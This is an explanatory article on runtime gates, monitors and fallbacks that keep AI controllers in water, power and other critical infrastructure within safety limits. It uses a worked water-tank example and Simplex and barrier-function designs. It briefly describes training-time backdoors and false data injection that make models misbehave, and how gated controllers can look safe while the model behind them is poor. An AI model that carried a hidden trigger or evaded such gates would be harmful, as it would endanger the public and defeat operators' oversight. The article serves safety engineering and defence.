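# Runtime risk controls and gating of AI decisions in critical infrastructure

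## What does AI decide in critical infrastructure, and what are runtime controls?

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, communications, finance and health care. Legal definitions vary a little. The European definition covers physical or virtual assets that vital societal functions depend on. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists the 11 sectors in the EU's 2022 directive: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. The American definition covers systems whose loss would significantly affect national security, the economy, public health or safety, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, which adds that private companies make up 80 percent of US owners and operators.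 Firms therefore make most of the choices about where to use AI.

These services run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A fault in OT can overflow a reservoir or black out a district, rather than just corrupt a record as in office IT. The main official document on AI in OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, most of them from allied countries. It follows US law in defining AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition covers both a demand forecast and a command to a valve, though the forecast does harm only if somebody or something acts on it.

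A runtime control is any check or limit that acts on an AI system's individual outputs while the system is operating. If a model sets a pump's speed based on how full a tank is, for instance, runtime controls could include a hard cap on the speed and a button the operator uses to approve each speed setting. Testing before deployment, by contrast, determines whether to install the model at all.

### Where AI sits in a control system

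Engineers often describe an industrial plant with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the physical equipment up to the business offices. CISA and its partners assign AI uses to each level:

| Level | What it contains | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate one process automatically | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
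| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems, and historians (databases of past readings) | Prediction of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT and corporate systems | Language models and AI agents for workflow, joint analysis of OT and IT data, threat detection |

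The agencies mix established uses with potential ones and give no numbers for either. In their examples, AI directly adjusts the process only at level 1. At levels 2 and 3, the models produce alerts and recommendations, and a person acts on them.

The type of model also varies by level. Conventional predictive models work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, mostly stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. One reason to keep them away from the equipment, according to CISA, is that they can fabricate plausible but false output and so "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

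The separation is already weakening. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, presents aLLarMa, an application that lets control-room staff ask plain-English questions about live alarms and network data. It keeps operational data apart from the language model and can run on a local server with no internet connection. EPRI claims that the design eliminates hallucinations but gives no error rates. The tool only advises, though its 2026 version has begun to offer "basic suggested actions".

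### Advice and action

An advisory AI gives its output to a person, who decides what to do, while an acting AI sends commands to the equipment. CISA calls these passive and active systems. Engineers have time to put a passive system's recommendations through the same change-management process as any other proposal, but with an active system, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Whether an AI system advises or acts depends on what its output is connected to, and the same model can do either. Many grid operators describe their own use as advisory; *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes it as decision support. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study, describes models that Californian utilities use to detect abnormal conditions near power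 lines. If such a model flags a high fire risk, the system can cut power to the line or change its protection settings. If the same flag goes to a dispatcher's screen instead, it is advice. However, if the dispatcher accepts every recommendation, the advisory system is in effect acting, with a short delay.

Stewart and colleagues write that utilities are still cautious about full autonomy, but some systems are closed-loop, meaning the AI's output changes the grid without a person in between. Entergy Louisiana, for example, uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure. It responds by sending a crew with a new transformer and by automatically rerouting power. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

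People can have different degrees of control over an AI that can act. With a human in the loop, the AI acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take control. Sharma and Pursiainen add two arrangements at the extremes, full automation and "human in command". Full automation suits tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. "Human in command" suits crises, with people setting the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the AI working only within them. A single utility may need all four arrangements at once for different functions.

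### How far adoption has gone

In 2026, utilities report using AI mostly to forecast, inspect or prioritise. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists load and weather forecasting, vegetation management, demand response and the pooling of small power sources. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) adds setting maintenance priorities, and reports that outputs that are uneven or cannot be audited are holding back wider use.

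Nobody seems to have a good count of the uses of AI in critical infrastructure. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, their AI policies and an inventory of every AI use in their operations. The regulators cited a "growing dependency", Utility Dive reports. The uses already known included outage prediction, the analysis of drone images of vegetation (by the New York Power Authority) and a National Grid system that looks for spare connection capacity for large customers.

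The surveys are hard to combine because each measures something different. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, while 7.9% had deployed it for several functions. Two security vendors co-sponsored that survey, and it covers tools that defend a plant, not tools that run one. In the water sector, an American Water Works Association (AWWA) survey found that 56% expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% had no policy governing AI use. The 56% figure does not show how many had deployed it. The survey drew 2,171 respondents in September and October 2025, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), based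 on a survey of 100 professionals, describes the use of AI to manage pipes, pumps and other assets as "almost nonexistent".

Such surveys may miss AI built into other products, which a utility can acquire through an ordinary upgrade. Vendors are adding AI to SCADA, outage-management and other grid software, and Idaho National Laboratory's page *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* tracks this product by product. Stewart and colleagues note that the meter maker Itron is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid.

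The fullest case for alarm comes from Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December. They argue that the adoption of AI is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks, and they compare this to the internet. Utilities gradually began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They see the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes. A failed model at a bank might produce an unneeded fraud alert, they write, whereas a failed control system at a utility might cut off power or water. The bank example understates what can go wrong in finance, which is also on the European list of critical sectors. They add two points that the internet comparison does not capture: AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications, so the dependence runs in both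 directions, and as AI displaces workers, fewer people remain who could intervene in real time or reverse course.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, likewise argues that industrial adoption is moving faster than security monitoring, though he runs Dragos, an OT security company. The water surveys don't fit this picture, since they show a sector that has barely started. This only partly weakens the Carnegie argument, whose main point is that adoption is hard to reverse. Safeguards are easier to add before a utility has rebuilt its staffing and procedures around a system, so the sectors that have adopted least have the most to gain from adding them early.

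### Why testing before deployment is not enough

In a hypothetical town, an AI sets the speed of the pump that fills the water tank. It makes a decision every 5 minutes, or 288 a day. The water level must stay between 2.0 m and 5.0 m. Operators in one control room monitor 40 such sites, where the AI systems make a total of 11,520 decisions a day, or one every 7.5 seconds on average.

Suppose the utility tests the AI at one site for 30 days and finds no bad decisions among 8,640. By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in *n* trials shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 3 in 8,640 here. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 36 bad decisions at that site over a year of 105,120 decisions. A longer test would lower the limit, but the rule also assumes that the decisions are independent of each other and that the coming year resembles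 the test month. In real plants, the second assumption regularly fails.

The model can fail slowly through drift, the loss of accuracy when operating conditions move away from the data it was trained on. A new housing estate drawing water from the tank would cause drift. The power grid faces the same problem on a larger scale. Stewart and colleagues point out that grid forecasts have traditionally relied on the weather and the time of day, whereas a data centre's demand follows its computing load. The model can also fail suddenly when someone changes the equipment. If a crew fits a larger pump, the speed that was correct for the old pump will move too much water.

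The model may also be wrong about rare states from the start. A combination of conditions that occurs once in 100,000 decisions would very probably be missing from the 30-day test, yet would occur about 42 times a year across the 40 sites. Training data tends to lack such cases too. Sharma and Pursiainen write that in novel conditions a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. These failures are more serious in infrastructure because its parts depend on each other, so a small fault in electricity or communications can spread far beyond where it began.

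Attackers can also cause failures, and can choose when. In false data injection, an intruder alters sensor readings so that a sound model makes a wrong decision. An intruder with access to the training process can instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

Utilities still have to test AI before going live. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to realistic non-production systems. But no standard method exists for testing whether an AI is safe for the grid in all scenarios, according to Stewart and colleagues, so some checking has to happen during operation. These runtime checks add components that can fail, and false alarms can stop a healthy plant or wear out the people who answer them.

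### The control chain

Runtime controls fit together as a chain between the model and the equipment. For the water tank it runs as follows:

1. The AI makes a proposal. It reads the tank level and the expected demand and puts forward a pump speed for the next 5 minutes.
2. A monitor watches the inputs, the outputs or the state of the plant, and signals when something is wrong, for instance when the level reading has not changed for an hour with the pump running. It blocks nothing itself.
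3. A gate stands between the AI and the pump. It passes, changes, delays or blocks each proposal. If the tank is almost full and the AI proposes full speed, the gate can cut the speed.
4. The pump carries out whatever the gate lets through. If the gate has blocked the AI, a fallback takes over: conventional automation (say, a float switch that starts and stops the pump at fixed levels), manual operation or a safe state.
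5. A person in the control room can override the result, which means cancelling, changing or replacing the AI's decision.
6. A log records the inputs, the proposal, the response of the monitor and the gate, the final command and any override.

Real systems may merge some of these parts or leave some out. A purely advisory system has no automatic gate, because the operator does that job. The log may be the part that utilities most lack. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

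The AI and the gate also have to fail independently. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 3.5 m, which indicates a half-full tank. The AI keeps pumping, a gate that relies on the same sensor approves every proposal, and the tank overflows. A second sensor, or a monitor that compares the level reading with the flow through the pump, would detect the fault.

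## How does a runtime gate stop an unsafe command?

A gate that blocks a command has to send the equipment another one, because the pump keeps running while people work out what went wrong. The gate therefore needs a replacement command and a rule for when to use it. Runtime assurance provides both. In this engineering approach, a simple, trusted mechanism keeps a complex, untrusted controller within safe limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe it as a division of labour in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. At the water tank, the AI would choose pump speeds that save electricity, and the gate would check only that the water level stays between 2.0 m and 5.0 m.

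This division makes verification much easier because engineers have to verify the gate and its replacement commands but not the AI, and they don't have to start again when someone retrains the AI. Hobbs and colleagues add that a gate should increase confidence in a controller that already deserves some, rather than substitute for that confidence. If the gate overrules the AI every hour, the tank stays within its limits, but the utility is paying for an AI and getting roughly the control that a float switch would provide.

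### Switching to a backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It consists of an untrusted high-performance controller, a monitor, a backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch. In one five-minute cycle at the tank, they work as follows:

1. The AI reads the level and the expected demand and proposes a pump speed.
2. The backup controller, here a float switch, produces its own command from the level alone.
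3. The monitor predicts the level at the end of the cycle if the pump follows the AI.
4. If the backup could still keep the tank within its limits from that predicted level, the switch passes the AI's command. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.
5. After a switch, the backup stays in control until a separate rule returns control to the AI.

In the control chain, the switch is the gate and the backup is the fallback. None of the steps depends on how the AI works, so the untrusted controller can be a neural network, a conventional optimiser or a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language models and similar systems. Under its research agenda, those models would help with perception and planning but would not directly control the equipment.

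### Why the gate has to act early

Step 4 checks whether the backup could still keep the tank within its limits, which is a stricter test than whether the tank is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no safety limit, but no brakes could prevent the crash. The safe set excludes such states because it contains only those from which a trusted controller can keep the system within every safety limit indefinitely.

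Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, calculate how close a simulated rover can get to an obstacle before the gate must take over. The rover's backup starts by braking as hard as it can. From a speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover stops in *v*²/(2*a*), which is 0.2 m at its top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². The researchers add 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for blind spots between the sensors. The gate therefore has to take over if the AI's next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle at full speed. At half speed, the limit is 0.26 m.

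The tank has a stopping distance too. Suppose the level can rise by 0.10 m per cycle, the backup needs one full cycle to stop the inflow, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.05 m. After the backup takes over, the level may still rise by 0.10 m, so the safe set ends at 4.90 m. But the gate has to switch before that, since it checks only once per cycle and the AI can add another 0.10 m between checks. The true level may also be 0.05 m above the reading. This gives:

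switch point = 5.0 − 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 4.75 m

In the worst case, the sensor reads 4.75 m when the true level is 4.80 m. The gate passes one more AI command, and the level reaches 4.90 m. The gate then switches, the backup takes one cycle to stop the inflow, and the level peaks at exactly 5.00 m. With a switch point of 4.80 m, the same sequence would end in an overflow.

The 2.0 m minimum needs its own calculation and is the harder limit to guarantee, because the backup can always stop a pump but cannot always pump faster than the town draws water. If demand stays above the pump's capacity for long enough, no starting level is safe. A car or a rover can usually stop and wait for help, but a water utility has to keep supplying water.

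An engineer can calculate the tank's safe set by hand in advance. For plants with many interacting variables, this is often impractical, and the region engineers can prove safe may be much smaller than the actual safe region. The alternative is to simulate the backup from the current state during operation and check that it reaches a known safe condition without crossing a limit. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better for complex or changing plants, but it needs more computing during operation, and its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they run.

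### Adjusting the command instead

A switch throws away the AI's whole command, even when a slightly lower pump speed would have been enough. A filter instead sends the permitted command that is closest to the AI's proposal. Most filters of this kind use a control barrier function, *h*, a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the top of the tank, *h* is the room left: 5.0 minus the level. When the controller works in cycles, every command has to satisfy

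*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *g*) × *h*(now)

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. In other words, one cycle may use up at most a fraction *g* of the remaining room. Hobbs and colleagues give the equivalent rule for continuous time, in which *h* may fall quickly far from the edge but not at all once it reaches zero.

Take *g* = 0.2 and a level of 4.6 m. The room left is 0.4 m, so after the next cycle at least 0.32 m must remain, and the level may rise by no more than 0.08 m. If the AI proposes a speed that would raise it by 0.10 m, the filter reduces the speed until the rise is 0.08 m. The same proposal has a different fate at other levels:

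| Level now | Room left (*h*) | Largest permitted rise | Proposed rise of 0.10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.20 m | Passes |
| 4.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.10 m | Passes |
| 4.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.08 m | Cut to 0.08 m |
| 4.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.02 m | Cut to 0.02 m |

A small *g* makes the filter intervene early and gently. At *g* = 1, it intervenes only when a single cycle would take the level past 5.0 m.

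This example is more optimistic than the one for switching because it assumes an exact level reading and a pump that responds at once. Measuring the room from 4.95 m instead of 5.0 m would cover the sensor error, but a slow pump would need a further allowance. The filter needs at least one command that satisfies the condition. At the top of the tank, turning the pump off always does, because the level then cannot rise. Elsewhere, safety limits can conflict or the equipment may be too weak to satisfy them, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for those cases.

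A shield does a similar job for controllers that learn by trial and error. Its designers write the safety rules in formal logic and use a model of the plant to work out which actions are acceptable in each state. The shield then replaces any other action with an acceptable one. According to Phan and colleagues, the original method needs a finite number of states and actions. For the tank, the designers would divide the level into bands and allow the pump a few fixed speeds, so the shield would amount to a lookup table.

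A controller that learns behind a shield may not learn to be safe by itself. Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version of the training, a backup replaced each unsafe action, and the network learned from the replacement. When the researchers tested these networks alone from 1,000 starting positions, every run ended in an unsafe action. Networks that instead received a penalty for their own unsafe proposals produced no unsafe actions. This is a reason for a utility to log what the AI proposed as well as what the pump did, since a well-gated plant's record can look perfect even when the model behind the gate is poor.

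### A gate in service: Auto GCAS

US Air Force F-16s have carried such a gate, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014. The human pilot is in the role of the untrusted controller. Auto GCAS constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now. When that path, with a safety margin, meets the terrain on a digital map, the backup controller performs its only manoeuvre, a fixed one that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

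Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but alarms alone could not save a pilot who was unable to respond. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

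One rescue shows that the system can work, but not how often it does. Hobbs and colleagues put its reliability at 98% but do not split the figure into missed dives and false pull-ups. The breakdown matters because a missed dive can kill the pilot, while a false pull-up could lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection altogether. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough.

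The designers ranked collision avoidance third among their main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study to define interference, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery does not count as interference if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

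Auto GCAS stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, which leaves a trained pilot flying the aircraft. The same rule would not suit an unattended pumping station, because it would leave an unchecked AI running the pump. The gate there should switch to the fallback when its own sensors fail.

### Unverified backups and the return to the AI

A float switch is simple enough to verify, but the backup for a larger system might need an optimiser or a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that removes the need to verify the backup. The backup turns each AI command into a plan that starts with that command and ends in a condition the system can maintain safely. A decision module simulates the plan and, if it is safe, stores it and carries out the AI's command. If the plan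 is unsafe or arrives late, the module carries out the next step of the last plan that passed.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the AI and the backup propose, if it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that the gate never interferes if the AI always leaves a way to recover, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Few real planners could meet these conditions, so some unnecessary interventions are likely.

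In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The module rejected the AI's command 10 times, and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7. In another, 15 simulated F-16s stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart as they crossed paths, where the minimum was 1,500. The method suits systems that have a safe state to end in. A plan for the water tank would have to end with the float switch controlling the pump, because the tank would eventually run dry if the pump stayed off.

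Early versions of Simplex left the AI disconnected until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues give two rules for returning control to the AI automatically. One is to simulate the AI for a number of steps and return control only if no new switch would occur in that time. The simpler rule is to wait until the plant is well away from the switching boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the gate still checks every command after the AI regains control.

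Their Neural Simplex design also retrains the AI while the backup is in control. The AI keeps proposing actions, though the system doesn't carry them out, and training penalizes it for each unsafe one. The gate switched to the backup in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs. The researchers then tested the AI without the gate from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unsafe action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unsafe action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. With a simulated artificial pancreas, they began with a deliberately under-trained controller that eventually proposed an unsafe insulin dose in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. Retraining in service means the AI running the plant is no longer the one the utility tested. The gate still enforces the safety limits, but nothing in the design prevents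 the AI from getting worse at its main job.

The results above all come from simulations, but Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a physical version around an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. A neural network balanced the pole, with a conventional controller as the backup. The monitor calculated an instability index that was 0 when the pole was balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. It switched to the backup at 1 and returned control to the network only when the index had fallen to 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the backup brought it back near the balance point, and the monitor then returned control to the network.

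The pendulum also shows how to protect a gate from the AI's own software. Nesti and colleagues ran the network on Linux and the safety functions on a small real-time operating system. Both ran on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. Only the safety side could reach the sensors and the motor. If Linux crashed or an attacker took it over, the backup would start once the network's answers stopped arriving on time or became dangerous. But the timing was tight, with the slowest response in 10,000 samples taking 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

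### What the guarantee depends on

A gate's guarantee depends on an accurate model of the plant. Suppose a crew fits a larger pump at the tank, and the level can now rise by 0.15 m per cycle. From a reading of 4.75 m, the level could in the worst case reach 4.75 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 5.10 m, and the tank would overflow even though every part of the gate works as verified. The correct switch point for the new pump is 4.65 m. Engineers should therefore redo the calculation whenever the equipment changes, though a change to the AI doesn't require it.

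Jäger and colleagues tested how well a gate works when its model is imperfect. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a path while they repeatedly sabotaged its main controller. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety proof, a gate that looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead always kept the robot within the limit, with a largest deviation of 0.98 m. On the real robot, one step of prediction allowed deviations of up to 11.4 m because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip. Ten steps appeared to be enough in a more detailed simulator, but the real robot still strayed beyond 1 m three times. Only 15 steps worked in every test, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m. The researchers found this number by experiment, so the safety proof does not cover the working gate. A utility should similarly expect to tune its gate on the real plant and allow wide margins.

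The sensors matter just as much. The 0.05 m allowance at the tank covers small errors, but not a stuck sensor. Engineers can add a second sensor, reject impossible or outdated readings, and use statistical checks to flag suspicious data. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every sensor works and leaves sensor faults to other methods. It also proves that a safety layer must not rely on any AI output that feeds the function the layer protects, because one fault can then disable both.

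Finally, the backup must be able to recover from every state in the safe set. Nesti and colleagues estimated their safe set numerically, then tested its boundary in simulation while varying the physical parameters by 5%. They found no state that the estimate wrongly counted as safe, but acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. They also left out the one-step prediction that a full guarantee requires, partly because their hardware could not compute it in time, and relied on the estimate being conservative. The operator of a commercial plant would be tempted to enlarge the safe set, because doing so reduces interruptions and nothing in normal operation reveals that the protection is weaker.

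### Conservatism, rapid switching and networks

Safety margins reduce the capacity the AI can use. The tank's switch point keeps the AI from using the top 0.25 m, and an equal margin at the bottom would bring the total to 0.5 m, a sixth of the usable range. More frequent checks would easily recover some of this capacity. If the gate checked the level every minute, the AI could add only 0.02 m between checks, and the switch point would rise to 4.83 m.

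More elaborate remedies use extra information about the situation. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two backups, a slow one that could recover from larger deviations and a fast one that recovered sooner. In simulation, with both, the AI could stray 0.44 m on average before the gate intervened, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the backups alone, a small gain for the extra complexity. On the real robot, all three failures at ten steps happened with both backups in use. Simulating the actual situation can give the AI more freedom than this. When four simulated F-16s crossed paths, the original collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and changed their courses much less.

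Bansal and colleagues made the safety layer of a self-driving car less cautious by letting it use the AI's lane detection. An earlier design braked for any obstacle near the car, including one in the next lane. The new version only releases the accelerator for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane. In ten simulated runs with such an obstacle, the car completed 70% of its routes, up from 10%, and neither version had a collision. The tests assumed stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. The researchers' equations show that the new version is more likely to crash than the old one if the AI misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane. They reply that a car that cannot find its lane is already unsafe and outside the guarantee. That is a fair defence of the proof, but the older design would have braked in some of those cases.

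A gate can also switch rapidly between the AI and the backup, which engineers call chatter. If the tank's gate returned control to the AI as soon as the reading fell to 4.74 m, the pump might start and stop for hours, wearing out the motor. The standard fix is hysteresis, which means switching to the backup at one threshold and returning at another, as in the pendulum example. With a return point of 4.40 m, the AI would have at least three cycles, or 15 minutes, before the next switch. The gate can also be latched, so that the backup stays in control until it meets a set condition or an operator resets the gate.

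Sources disagree on whether filters avoid chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say they do, because the correction changes smoothly. Jäger and colleagues list it as a main weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the limit on and off. How much this matters depends on the plant and the noise. At the tank, a sensor error of 0.05 m changes the permitted rise by only 0.01 m when *g* is 0.2, but the same error near a switch point can turn the pump fully on or off.

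Networks are harder to protect because gates that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Mehmood and colleagues ran a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft between every pair in a group of three. Two of the aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When a single decision module checked all three paths together, the minimum distance was 1,602 feet. The same could happen with two pumps on a shared main. When the gate at one tank stops its pump, the pressure in the main drops, and the other pump may deliver more water than its own gate accounts for.

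A joint check is the most direct remedy, but it needs a model of the whole network and reliable communication with every site. Where that is unrealistic, each gate can be set for the worst effect that neighbouring sites might have. If the second tank could rise by 0.15 m per cycle when the first pump stops, its gate should switch at 4.65 m, which leaves more of the tank's capacity unused. Gates can also require incompatible actions, for example when one must stop a pump to protect a tank and another must run it to maintain pressure for firefighting. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system for aircraft that deals with the most critical danger first, even if that breaks a lesser limit. They also describe nested designs, with a gate at every level from mission planning down to basic stability. A water utility could combine these ideas by checking the whole network centrally and giving each site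 a cautious local gate that keeps working when the connection fails.

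## How can an operator tell that an AI output should not be trusted?

A gate can keep the water level in the tank between 2.0 m and 5.0 m without detecting that the AI is choosing poor pump speeds. Other AI outputs, such as demand forecasts, have no safe set to check against. The monitor is meant to detect bad outputs in both cases.

The right answer usually isn't known yet when the AI produces an output, so a monitor has to compare the output, or the data behind it, with something else, such as a fixed limit, the laws of physics, the AI's record, its training data or another model. That choice largely determines which errors the monitor will miss.

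### Limits, physics and second sensors

A range check flags impossible values, such as a negative pump speed, and a rate check flags impossible changes. For example, if a tank's level can rise by at most 0.10 m per five-minute cycle, a reading that jumps from 3.2 m to 3.9 m in one cycle means the sensor is faulty. These checks need no training data and rarely raise false alarms, but they miss any wrong value that looks plausible.

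A physical model can catch some faulty sensor readings. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 100 m². If flow meters show 10 m³ of water entering and 4 m³ leaving during a cycle, the level should rise by 0.06 m. Engineers call the gap between the expected and measured rise the residual. A stuck sensor shows no rise, so the residual is 0.06 m, barely more than the sensor's normal error of 0.05 m. After five such cycles, the total residual is 0.30 m, and the fault is obvious.

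The same method works on an AI's outputs. Some neural networks estimate the voltages and power flows in a grid, which must obey Kirchhoff's laws: the currents entering a junction equal those leaving it, and the voltages around any loop sum to zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such networks after changes to the grid's layout and loads, and found that a low average error did not guarantee a physically possible result. Checking an output against these laws is much easier than solving for the flows, so a monitor can check every output. But an output that obeys both laws can still be wrong if the load data behind it are wrong.

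A second sensor, such as a pressure gauge at the base of the tank, can check the first without relying on a model. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but it takes a third sensor to show which.

### Control charts

Statistical process control compares an AI with its own record. CISA and its partners suggest using it to flag outliers in the downtime predicted by an AI that recommends maintenance. For a forecasting AI, an engineer could record the errors during a period of good performance, calculate their mean and standard deviation, and flag any later error more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, about 1 in 370 will be flagged by chance while the AI is still performing well, so an AI that makes 288 forecasts a day would cause a false alarm on most days.

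This chart reacts slowly to small, lasting changes. If a new housing estate shifts the average error by half a standard deviation, the chart takes an average of 155 cycles, or 13 hours, to flag it. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the errors beyond a small allowance, so many slight errors in the same direction eventually raise an alarm. With the same false-alarm rate, it would detect the shift in about 30 cycles, or two and a half hours.

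Checking more often also causes more false alarms. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check would produce about three a day at the tank. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the probability of even one false alarm over a whole run. In simulations of safe systems, the alarm rate stayed below that limit.

### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

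Control charts on forecast errors work only after the outcome is known. A monitor can act earlier by checking whether the current input resembles the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple version for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their monitor measures four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and flags the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. Because it checks each property separately, it can miss unusual combinations. At the water tank, for example, the training data may include hot days and days with low demand, but no hot days with low demand.

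Nearest-neighbour scores can detect such combinations. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, use one with a learned simulator of a wastewater plant, which lets operators try out a change in aeration before making it. The score works as follows:

1. The monitor converts the plant's recent conditions and the proposed actions into numbers on a common scale.
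2. It finds the 10 most similar sets of conditions among 64 stored examples.
3. It calculates the average distance to those conditions, and the average distance from the proposed actions to the actions in the same 10 examples.
4. It combines the two distances with weights of 0.35 and 0.65, and flags the proposal if the result is above the 90th percentile for the stored examples.

Unfamiliarity was a poor predictor of danger. In a replay of records from a plant near Copenhagen, a monitor that used only this score had an unsafe acceptance rate of 27%. Adding a second test, described below, reduced that rate to 5%. At another Danish plant, the stricter combination rejected safe actions only because they were new.

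Ensemble disagreement is another early signal. Engineers train several models on different samples of the data, or from different random starting points, and measure the spread of their answers. If five models forecast the town's demand for the next hour as 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 m³, the standard deviation is 1.6 m³. If they forecast 40, 52, 58, 75 and 90 m³, it is about 20 m³, and the operator should rely on none of them. Models tend to diverge where the training data did not determine the answer. But they can agree on a wrong answer, especially if they all learned from the same flawed data.

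The second test by Simethy and colleagues compares a single model's predictions for the same action. The simulator predicts the effect of a proposed action in a single run, then again in segments that begin at the largest changes in the controls or the inflow. If one prediction crosses the safety limit and another does not, the monitor rejects the action. In one example, the single run predicted a nitrous oxide peak of 0.0426, below the limit of 0.0465, but a segmented run predicted 0.0549. A detailed reference simulation put the true peak at 0.0599.

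### Conformal prediction

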